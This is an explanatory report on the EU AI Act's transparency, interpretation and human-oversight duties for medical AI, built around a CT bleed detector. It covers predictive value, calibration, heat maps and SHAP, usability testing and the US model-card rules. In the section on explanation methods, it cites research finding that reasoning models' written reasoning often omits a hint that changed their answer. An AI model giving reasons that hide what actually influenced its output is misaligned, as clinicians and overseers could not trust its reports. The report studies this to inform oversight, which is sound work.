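The article also requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. Recital 72, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*, adds that providers should take account of what deployers can be expected to know and include illustrative examples where appropriate. For example, the provider could include a scan in which the software wrongly flagged a calcium deposit, which would teach a radiologist more than a sentence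 about "hyperdense non-haemorrhagic findings". The instructions must also be in a language that deployers easily understand, as determined by the member state.

According to the same recital, this information should help deployers choose the right system. Article 13 requires only that the instructions accompany the system, so a hospital that wants to compare three detectors may have to ask each maker for the instructions during the tender.

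### Why a bare accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a brochure for the bleed detector promises "95% accuracy". A hospital can't tell from this how many of the flags will be right. For that, it needs three figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it leaves unflagged.
- Prevalence is the share of all scans that show a bleed.

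From these it can calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. For example, two hospitals might each use a bleed detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 1,000 head scans. The first is a specialist centre that receives patients other hospitals already suspect of having a bleed, and 20% of its scans show one. The second scans almost everyone who has bumped their head, and only 2% of its scans show a bleed.

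| | Specialist centre (20%) | General hospital (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 200 | 20 |
| Bleeds flagged | 190 | 19 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 1 |
| Scans without a bleed | 800 | 980 |
| False flags | 40 | 49 |
| All flags | 230 | 68 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 28% |
| Share of all scans classified correctly | 95% | 95% |

The software is equally good in both hospitals, but the general hospital has far more healthy scans for every bleed, and 5% of those healthy scans produce a false flag. As a formula:

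positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For the general hospital, this is 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28%. If it scans 50 heads a day, its radiologists will see three or four flags, of which on average only one will be right. The radiologists may well start to ignore the flags. Those at the specialist centre would have good reason to take every flag seriously.

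Accuracy can be an uninformative measure if it means the share of all scans classified correctly. By that definition, it is 95% in both hospitals, as the last row of the table shows. But a program that never flagged anything would score 98% in the general hospital and miss every bleed.

The hospital can find its own prevalence in its radiologists' reports. The provider has to supply the sensitivity and specificity, measured at the threshold the hospital will use, because both change with the threshold. If a provider advertises only that "83% of flags are correct", the hospital also needs the prevalence in the provider's test. Without it, the general hospital might expect 83% of its own flags to be correct, when the figure would be 28%.

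The size of the test also matters, because a sensitivity of 95% could mean that the software found 19 of 20 bleeds or 950 of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval, a measure of statistical uncertainty, runs from about 76% to 99% in the first case and from about 93% to 96% in the second. Khan and Saeed include uncertainty among the information Article 13 calls for, although the article does not use the word.

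Even sensitivity and specificity may not be the same from one hospital to another. If the test scans mostly showed large bleeds, the detector will probably have lower sensitivity in a hospital that sees many small ones. The provider should therefore describe the types and sizes of bleeds in its test scans. A hospital may also lack the staff to verify the provider's figures on its own scans.

Article 13 requires "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" but doesn't specify a metric or mention prevalence. A notified body could still require the provider to state both, under the items on test data and on interpreting outputs. The simplest solution would be for the provider to list the positive predictive value at several levels of prevalence, so that each hospital could look up the value for its own prevalence.

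### The draft standard and ISO/IEC 12792

The draft European standard that corresponds to Article 13 is now prEN 18229-2, but its part number has changed twice this year. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) listed logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. By March, CEN had a project for a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. A provider using a guide written last winter could easily consult the wrong draft.

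CEN describes Part 2 as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency for any sector. Because it is so general, the provider and the notified body will probably have to decide whether a bleed detector's instructions need results for patients with previous brain surgery. CEN is also preparing a Part 4 on accuracy, which matters for instructions because the provider has to choose which metrics to include.

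The European edition of ISO/IEC 12792 came out in November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). The standard is a taxonomy, or ordered vocabulary, that defines pieces of information about an AI system and describes their relevance to different groups' aims. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, a blog post from the British standards body BSI, Serwano explains that this information helps people understand how a system was developed and how to manage the risks of using it.

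The maker of the bleed detector could use the taxonomy to separate the server requirements, which the hospital's IT staff need, from the known causes of false flags, which the radiologists need. A common vocabulary would also help hospitals compare products. But following the taxonomy does not show that the instructions satisfy Article 13, because a provider could still write only one vague sentence under the heading "limitations".

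### What providers disclose

Researchers began measuring how much makers of medical AI told the public well before the AI Act's duties applied. In 2022, *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* tested a questionnaire on three medical AI tools. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) examined all 14 AI-based radiology products in class IIb, the MDR's second-highest risk class, that were then available with a CE mark. The mark shows that a product meets EU requirements. They collected public documents from the makers' websites, scientific publications and EUDAMED, the European database of medical devices.

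The researchers checked these documents against 55 questions about development, validation, ethics and the limits of use. They gave one point for fully available information, half a point for partly available information and none for missing information. The products scored between 3.5 points (6.4%) and 33.5 points (60.9%), with a median of 16 (29.1%).

Some of the largest gaps were in information that Article 13 now lists, or comes close to listing. Documents on training data were often missing, and the makers rarely explained how limits on use varied between patient groups or medical settings. If the bleed detector's documents had such a gap, a hospital could not tell whether the maker had tested the software on patients like its own.

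The scores do not measure compliance with the law. Fehr and colleagues designed the questionnaire themselves from guidelines on trustworthy AI, and it covered ethical matters that device instructions need not address. They also assessed only public documents, so a maker that gave its customers a detailed manual but published little would have scored badly. The audit does show that a hospital relying on public documents could usually learn less than a third of what the researchers were looking for.

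### The American label and its removal

The United States tried a more prescriptive approach for software in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies record software. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz. A change to the certification rules could therefore reach almost every American hospital.

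ONC made such a change with its HTI-1 rule, which applied to "predictive decision support interventions". DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) describes these as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk category, the definition did not depend on the tool's risk. However, Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* explains that the duty covered only tools supplied by developers of certified software. It would have covered a sepsis warning that came with the record software, but normally not a bleed detector from a separate imaging company.

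From January 2025, developers had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each such tool. These covered who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the descriptions had to be in plain language and available on screen, directly or through a link. People in the field call this kind of short, standardised summary a model card. Article 13 requires much of the same information, but the provider does not have to show it on the screen where a clinician works.

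Article 13 also has no item on funding. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the American rules, illustrates why funding matters with a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments. The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denied requests. A doctor who knew that would probably look more closely at a denial.

ONC is now abolishing the label. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026, and the 31 attributes cease to be a federal requirement on 28 December. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule removes only 14. The rule still drops the model card requirement, even though, according to Nonalgorithmic,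 a large majority of those who commented on it wanted to keep it. It also ends the developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but this estimate does not show what the model cards cost.

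The argument about clinicians is a good reason not to show 31 items to a doctor on a night shift, but a weaker reason to abolish the information. Nonalgorithmic and some of the commenters reply that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and supervise software. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to AI governance, supports this. It makes the attributes a required item on the checklist for accepting a clinical AI tool, and reports that several large academic hospitals adopted the model card format because of the rule. The argument about the FDA is incomplete, because many of these tools fall outside the agency's review.

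### Trade secrets and the length of the document

The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of HTI-5's changes and called for a "clear, practical, and sustainable" framework. It argued on practical grounds and did not mention trade secrets. These are still an obvious concern for a provider under Article 13, because instructions for use go to every customer and a competitor can probably obtain a copy. The technical documentation is safer because the notified bodies and authorities that see it must keep it confidential.

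This concern is stronger for some items than for others. From a description of the training data, a rival might learn which hospitals to approach for scans or how the provider labelled difficult cases. The provider can argue that such details are not "appropriate" for the instructions and belong in the technical documentation. But sensitivity, specificity and results by age group reveal almost nothing about how to build a detector. A poor result for older patients may reduce sales, but that is no reason to withhold it from a hospital that treats them.

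Sometimes the provider does not have the information either. If it built its product on another company's general-purpose AI model, it may know little about the data behind that model. Khan and Saeed warn that a device maker in this position is fully responsible for compliance but may have no contractual way to make the other company hand over its documentation. They recommend making the documentation a condition of supply.

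Providers can also reasonably argue for short documents, because a radiologist will not read ninety pages and may miss the two warnings that matter in a long list. But a provider that fears a lawsuit has a reason to warn of everything. Hospitals can reasonably ask for detail, since the general hospital in the example could not have calculated its 28% from a one-page summary that gave only "95% accuracy".

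A provider can serve both groups by putting a one-page card at the front of the full instructions. For the bleed detector, the card could give the intended purpose, the sensitivity and specificity, the most common causes of error and the types of patients the software has not been tested on. The tables of results and the log codes would follow. The card must carry the version number, because a retrained model may have different weaknesses, and a radiologist using last year's card could look out for the wrong ones.

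American hospitals that want the 31 attributes after December will have to write them into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with every model update. The maker of a bleed detector owes a European hospital that buys it before August 2028 the instructions that the MDR requires, but the hospital may likewise have to negotiate for results by patient group, planned changes and a guide to the logs.

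## What a user needs in order to understand an output

At the general hospital, only about 28% of the detector's flags are right, so a radiologist who opens a flagged scan has to decide how much to trust that flag. Two provisions of the AI Act apply here. Article 13(1), in the European Commission's published text, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 4(c) requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system "to correctly interpret" its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

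Article 13 concerns what an organisation can work out about an output, perhaps with a manual and plenty of time, while Article 14 concerns what a person can understand while using the system. Neither article defines "interpret", and much of the dispute about explainable AI comes from that omission.

### Meaning, reliability, reasons and mechanism

People who say that a user "understands" an output may have any of four things in mind.

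| What the user knows | Answer for a flagged head scan | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| What the output means | The score reached the threshold, so the software moved the scan up the list; this is not a diagnosis | Everyone who sees the list |
| How reliable it is | About 28% of flags at this hospital are right, and fewer where there are calcium deposits | The radiologist and the hospital |
| Why the software produced it | A bright area near the left temple raised the score | The radiologist, and engineers looking for faults |
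| How the model works inside | Millions of numerical weights turn the images into a score | Developers and, to some extent, notified bodies |

A user can have one of these without the others. A junior doctor may know the detector's sensitivity and still believe that the software has cleared every scan it didn't flag. A radiologist who sees the bright area marked on the image knows why the software flagged the scan, but not how often such areas turn out to be calcium.

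For the CT flag, the radiologist most needs to know what it means and how reliable it is, because they have the scan and can check the finding directly. A mark on the suspicious area saves time when there are 160 images to look through. The model's internal weights would not help the radiologist with this check.

Explanations also help little with the errors that do the most harm. When the detector missed the 71-year-old woman's bleed, it raised no flag, so there was no output to explain. A warning that it often misses thin bleeds would have helped her more than any explanation feature.

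Users have more need to know what an output is based on when they cannot check it themselves. Suppose a program warns that a patient will probably develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. A nurse cannot check this warning by looking at an image, and would want to know whether it is based on a rising fever or a mistyped blood pressure.

Interpretation is knowing what an output means and how far to rely on it. An explanation gives the reason for the output, which may help with interpretation but does not guarantee it.

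### Does the Act require explanation methods?

The field of explainable AI develops methods for giving reasons for a model's outputs. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether providers must use these methods.

Those who think the AI Act requires explanations start with Article 14(4)(c). *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) takes the article's phrase "interpretation tools and methods" to mean explainable AI and concludes that the Act seems to require explanations created after the decision. Article 13(3) also requires the instructions to describe the system's capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points to recital 27, which treats explainability as part of transparency. Nannini (2024), in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reads the final Act as requiring providers to ensure explanations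 of both how a system operates and its individual outputs.

The same provisions also support the opposite reading. The item on explaining outputs begins with "where applicable", which suggests that not every system needs that capability. Under Article 14, overseers are to take account of the tools "available", which excludes tools the provider never built. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself. When lawmakers wanted a right to explanation, they wrote one into Article 86 and placed the duty on deployers.

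The Act's emphasis on interpretation tools weakened during drafting. Under the Commission's proposal, overseers were to take account "in particular" of the system's characteristics and the interpretation tools, but the final text replaces "in particular" with "for example". Even under the earlier wording, *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) found that the Act required explanations of single outputs only indirectly, although the paper expected many providers to need them for effective oversight. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, found that amendments in 2022 had weakened explainability in favour of traceability and oversight.

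In the best-known analysis, *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argue that the Act relies on documentation and human oversight, and neither requires explainable AI nor bans "black-box" systems, whose workings people cannot follow. Their technical argument, as Nannini summarises it, is that current explanations can be unstable, the field has no standard way to evaluate them, and they may increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A law that required such methods could therefore make oversight worse. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, had also thought it arguable that even high-risk systems carry no duty of explainability. Both papers analysed drafts of the Act, but the change to "for example" strengthens their reading.

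Work on the adopted Act now focuses mostly on when a provider might need an explanation method. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, distinguishes broad interpretability, or understanding how a system generally works, from narrow interpretability, or understanding why it gave a certain output. Schnurr argues that information about a system's capabilities and limits can generally satisfy Article 13, and that guidelines for each field should specify where explanation methods are necessary. Amazon, Microsoft and two national regulators were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. Pavlidis (2024), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, treats explainability as more central to the Act but finds the exact techniques and requirements unsettled.

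Official guidance for device makers is more demanding. MDCG 2025-6, a question-and-answer document endorsed in June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group of national authorities and the EU's AI Board, describes transparency and explainability as "binding obligations" for high-risk medical AI (MDCG, 2025). It calls for deployers to understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI components and mentions interpretation tools as one means of achieving this. But the document is not legally binding and does not name a particular method, so a maker could argue that clear instructions and a well-designed screen achieve the same understanding.

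The narrower reading fits the text better. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret outputs correctly, but it lets the provider choose how to achieve this. If nurses cannot make sense of a sepsis warning without knowing which measurements drove it, the provider has to show those measurements. For the bleed detector, a mark on the image and honest information about errors are probably enough.

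### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods cannot reliably explain an individual output to a doctor. An explanation method replaces a complicated model with a simpler summary, which must leave something out. For any one patient, the doctor can't tell whether the missing part mattered. The doctor also has to interpret the summary, and is likely to assume that the model relied on what a human expert would have. If the software highlights the correct part of the lung on an X-ray, for instance, the doctor assumes it has recognised pneumonia there. A convincing explanation can therefore reassure the doctor even when the output is wrong.

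They accept that explanations help developers find faults across many cases. For decisions about individuals, they prefer thorough validation, including in patients unlike those in the training data. Medicine already relies on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials show it works, although researchers still do not fully understand how.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, shares the distrust of explanations added afterwards but concludes instead that developers should build models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Schnurr notes that simpler models typically lose some accuracy. Rudin disputes that this is generally true, especially for data in tables, where each column has a clear meaning. It is harder to see how a short list of rules could work on raw CT images.

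Another reply is that validation gives only averages. The radiologist cannot tell from the hospital's 28% which of today's four flags is correct, whereas an explanation can sometimes expose an obvious mistake, for example if the software has highlighted a metal hair clip. This reply has some force, but it supports using explanations mainly as grounds for doubt. A highlighted bright spot inside the brain is only a weak reason to believe a flag, because the spot could be calcium.

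### How the main aids work and where they fail

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. One common type calculates how much a slight change to each small part of the image would change the detector's score, then marks the most influential parts in red over the scan. The map shows the radiologist which parts of the scan influenced the score, but not what the model identified the spot as.

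The map may also misrepresent how the model works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) erased what image models had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers. Some methods still drew nearly the same maps, so those maps mostly traced edges in the picture. Other methods passed the test. *Benchmarking saliency methods for deep learning chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of disease. All seven located the disease less well than a human expert did, particularly when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape, as is the case with a thin layer of blood.

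Some software shows similar cases instead. It turns each scan into a long list of numbers, searches an archive for the scans with the closest lists, and displays them with their final diagnoses. Radiologists may find this natural because they learn from past cases too. But two scans may have similar lists because they came from the same scanner or because both patients tilted their heads. If most scans in the archive show a bleed, four of the five closest cases may show one even when the new patient's risk is low.

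Feature weights suit programs that use separate measurements, such as age and blood pressure. The most popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show how feature contributions can mislead, using a model that predicts heart disease. For one 43-year-old patient, the contribution of age is −0.22, while for a 53-year-old it is about zero. In some cases, the model would give the first patient a lower risk if he were ten years older, although a doctor would naturally conclude the opposite from these values.

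This is because the other contributions can also change with age. Suppose the average prediction is 0.40 and the patient's contributions are −0.22 for age, +0.35 for chest pain during exercise and +0.05 for everything else, which gives 0.58. Ten years later, the contribution of age has risen to zero, but the model treats chest pain at 53 as less unusual and adds only 0.05 for it. The new prediction is 0.40 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.50, lower than before. The doctor's conclusion would be safe only if the model were additive, meaning that the effect of each input did not depend on the others, and few modern models are additive.

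A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. The software searches for a nearby case on the other side of the decision threshold and reports the difference. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would have qualified with $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, but she is now 34 and earns more, and the model may refuse her at that age and income even with $14,000. The bank's statement was true only if her other details stayed the same.

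A program can erase the bright spot from the scan and report that the score falls from 0.83 to 0.20. This confirms that the spot affected the score, which the radiologist had probably guessed, but it does not show whether the spot was blood. Editing may also leave traces in the image that affect the score.

Günther and colleagues propose that the provider test how far each feature-weight or counterfactual explanation holds and print the result on an "explanation card". For feature weights, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies one input at a time, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the two lines lie far apart, the card carries a warning not to use the plot as a guide to the model's behaviour. For counterfactuals, an example card based on old German credit data states that saving 100 marks will be enough for one loan applicant, provided that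 he does not open a current account in the meantime, which is not an obvious condition. The cards partly answer the objection about individual patients because they show when a summary has left out something important. They have not yet been tested with users, and a doctor would need time to read one.

Language models can write fluent reasons for their conclusions, for example in a draft radiology report, but these reasons are further output from the model and may not describe the process that led to the conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's supposed answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. This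 is a problem for hospitals because the text reads equally well whether or not it mentions what influenced the answer. If a request form says "suspected bleed", a model might base its finding on that suspicion but justify it entirely from the image.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Many systems show a number with each output, such as 0.90. Users tend to read this as a 90% chance that the output is right, which is correct only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the scans that a perfectly calibrated bleed detector scores at 0.90, nine in ten show a bleed.

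The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts the scans into groups by score. For each group, the engineer compares the average score with the share of scans that really show a bleed, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (scans in group ÷ all scans) × |average score − actual share of bleeds|

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 scans:

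| Score | Scans | Average score | Scans with a bleed | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 800 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 to 0.49 | 50 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 or more | 150 | 0.90 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.064, an average error of about six percentage points. The average is low because most scans are easy ones at the bottom of the range, where the error is only three points. For the flagged scans, which the radiologist mostly cares about, the software overstates the chance of a bleed by 20 points. A brochure could make the software look good by quoting only the average, so a hospital should ask for the whole table.

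A low ECE does not make a detector useful, either. In this example, 118 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed. A program that gave every scan a score of 0.118 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not distinguish scans with a bleed from scans without one.

Developers can often improve calibration after training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks they tested were often overconfident, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling helped a great deal. It divides the model's raw outputs by a single number chosen using separate data. This changes the stated confidence but not the order of scans on the reading list.

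Such a correction may not hold at another hospital. If a detector is perfectly calibrated at the specialist centre, where 20% of scans show a bleed, the odds of a bleed there are 1 to 4 before the score is known and 4 to 1 after a score of 0.80, so the score multiplies the odds by 16. At the general hospital, where 2% of scans show a bleed, the starting odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 16 gives 16 to 49, or a chance of about 25%. Even if bleeds and healthy brains look the same in both places, as this calculation assumes, a score of 0.80 would mean a probable bleed at the specialist centre but a probable false alarm at the general hospital. A provider that shows scores to clinicians should either adjust them for each site or avoid presenting them as probabilities.

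### Testing whether users understand

A provider can find out whether people interpret its outputs correctly by watching them use the system. Notified bodies can check documents and accuracy figures against fixed criteria, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that such methods do not easily show whether human oversight is effective. Medical device makers have an established method for part of the problem, called usability engineering, in which they design and test a product with its intended users to find and reduce errors of use. The international standard for usability engineering of medical devices is IEC 62366-1.

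Under the standard, the manufacturer first describes the intended users, their training and their workplace. For the bleed detector, the users are radiologists in a dim reading room and perhaps also emergency doctors viewing the list on a noisy ward. The manufacturer then identifies the situations in which a mistake could hurt someone. The standard calls these hazard-related use scenarios, and the FDA refers to critical tasks. One such task is deciding what to do with a patient whose scan has no flag.

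Manufacturers run formative tests during design to find problems while they are still easy to fix. A manufacturer might show six doctors a screen with a green tick beside each unflagged scan and ask what the tick means. If two answer "no bleed", the designers can replace the tick with the words "analysed, not flagged" and test again with other doctors.

A summative test of the finished design provides the evidence that people can use the product safely. The FDA's guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. They work through realistic cases without help: a visible bleed that the software missed, a flag on a calcium deposit, and an analysis that failed because half the images were missing. The testers record what each participant does and afterwards ask why. They investigate every serious mistake, because even with a pass rate of 93%, the remaining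 failures could come from a misunderstanding that will injure someone.

A summative test with 15 participants can miss problems. If 5% of doctors would misread the "incomplete series" notice, the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The participants also know that someone is watching. The test can show that doctors understand a flag in a quiet room, but measuring how many wrong flags they will accept after months of routine use takes experiments with clinicians.

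MDCG confirms that the MDR requires makers of medical AI to apply usability engineering. They must reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking account of what users know and whether training would help. MDCG also states that both the MDR and the AI Act require makers to document the process and its results. A maker can therefore use the same usability file as evidence for Article 14, if it adds test tasks in which the AI is wrong. Older test plans may lack such tasks because they focused more on mistakes in operating the device than on users accepting incorrect outputs.

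The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The version that CEN put out for comment in August 2026 has a clause on interpreting outputs, which covers both support for the people assigned to oversight and their training material. A separate clause provides for tests of automation bias, which IEC 62366-1 does not single out. Like the parts on logging and transparency, the standard is not specific to any sector, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so it will not specify how to label a scan without a flag. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish authority, offers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready.

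### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A product that clinicians can understand may therefore fall outside the FDA's device rules, whereas a high-risk product in Europe must be understandable and also meet all the other requirements.

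This exemption does not cover the bleed detector, because the American statute excludes software that analyses medical images. It might cover a program that suggests antibiotics based on laboratory results and published guidelines.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes what independent review involves. The developer should state the intended use and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data it draws on and how well it performed in validation. The software should also point out relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing or unusual values. Most of this information concerns what the output means and how reliable it is, and none of it requires a heat map or SHAP values. If a decision is too urgent for the clinician to review the basis for the output, the software fails the FDA's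 test for independent review, however well its developer has documented it.

That last condition, on the time a user has, would be a useful addition to European practice, because a radiologist with two minutes for each scan cannot use an explanation that takes four minutes to read. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the "context of use", which surely includes the time available, but it does not mention time explicitly.

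### What patients can ask for

Articles 13 and 14 serve the hospital and its staff. A patient who wants to know why she waited has to look elsewhere.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer owes this explanation to anyone whom the decision significantly affects in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only some of the uses listed in Annex III. A patient ranked by an emergency triage program could rely on it. The woman with the missed bleed could not if the bleed detector is high-risk only as a medical device under Annex I, although the software may have affected her just as much.

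*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Schnurr reads the article more narrowly, as a right to learn what part the system played rather than why it produced its output. On that reading, a hospital could tell a patient that the program ranked her as non-urgent and a nurse accepted the ranking. She would not learn whether the program had misjudged her symptoms.

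An older right in the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the outcome might be. That would be a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses already described. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

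AlgoSoc suggests that Article 86 may have little practical effect given this GDPR right. It could matter more in hospitals, because a person usually makes the final decision there. Article 86 requires only that the deployer decide "on the basis of" the system's output, so it can still apply when a nurse has approved the program's ranking.

The GDPR might also apply more broadly than it first appears. Nannini recounts a 2023 ruling in which the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. No person decides the order of the radiologist's reading list each night, so the woman could argue that the software alone decided how long her scan waited. The hospital would reply that a radiologist read every scan and that the order was only an internal matter. It is uncertain which argument would succeed.

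## How people intervene and how records show it

A radiologist who interprets a flag correctly also needs a way to act on it. Suppose they open a flagged scan, recognise calcium and want to dismiss the flag, but the reading list has no button for this. The scan stays near the top, and a colleague opens it again an hour later. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to prevent such situations, but it has no rule on how to show afterwards that a person had a real chance to intervene.

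### The five abilities in Article 14

Paragraph 4 of the article, which the European Commission reproduces on its help desk, lists five abilities that overseers need. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The table applies this to the bleed detector, using invented measures.

| Ability | What the provider supplies | What the hospital organises |
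|---|---|---|
| Know the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Results by patient group; a visible notice when an analysis fails | Training before the first shift; someone who checks the weekly flag rate |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Labels that don't present an unflagged scan as normal; a practice mode with deliberate errors | Practice sessions; enough time for each scan |
| Interpret outputs correctly | A mark on the suspicious area; known causes of false flags | The share of flags that are right at this hospital |
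| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Buttons to dismiss a flag and to move a scan by hand | Permission for the radiologist to use them without asking anyone |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A stop function that leaves the list in a safe order | A rule on who may stop it at night and how staff then sort the scans |

A radiologist disregards a flag by reading the scan as if the flag were not there. They override the software by moving an unflagged scan to the top, and reverse its output by returning the scans it pushed down to their old places. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, treats a system as deficient unless each of these actions works separately and in the time available during operation. Reversal is the hardest to provide because restoring a scan's place on the list does not undo the time the patient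 has already waited.

If the radiologist uses the stop function to switch off a faulty detector but the list keeps the order the detector gave it, the fault still affects patients. A safe state might put emergency cases first and the rest in order of arrival, with a notice that the detector is off. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the provider must build in constraints that the system cannot override, and the hospital must suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises.

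The division of duties between provider and deployer is least convincing for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 addresses only the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload, tiredness and training. The maker of the bleed detector can reword a label, for example, but only the hospital can hire a second night radiologist. The hospital's duties in Article 26 do not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together to require the hospital to make its staff aware of the bias too, as far as it controls the causes.

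They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notification requirement and only tell users that automation bias exists. They also warn that a provider that wants to look compliant might do the opposite and fill the screen with doubts about its system's output. Radiologists might then reject correct flags, and the hospital and its patients would bear the consequences.

### How reaction time limits the choice of measure

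The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, gives providers a way to choose among measures. The public comment period ended on 7 October 2026. In the draft, CEN distinguishes three categories of measure according to when a person becomes involved:

- Retrospective review, in which a person checks outputs after the system has acted on them
- Alert-triggered intervention, in which a signal calls a person to a particular case
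- Continuous monitoring, in which a person watches the system while it runs

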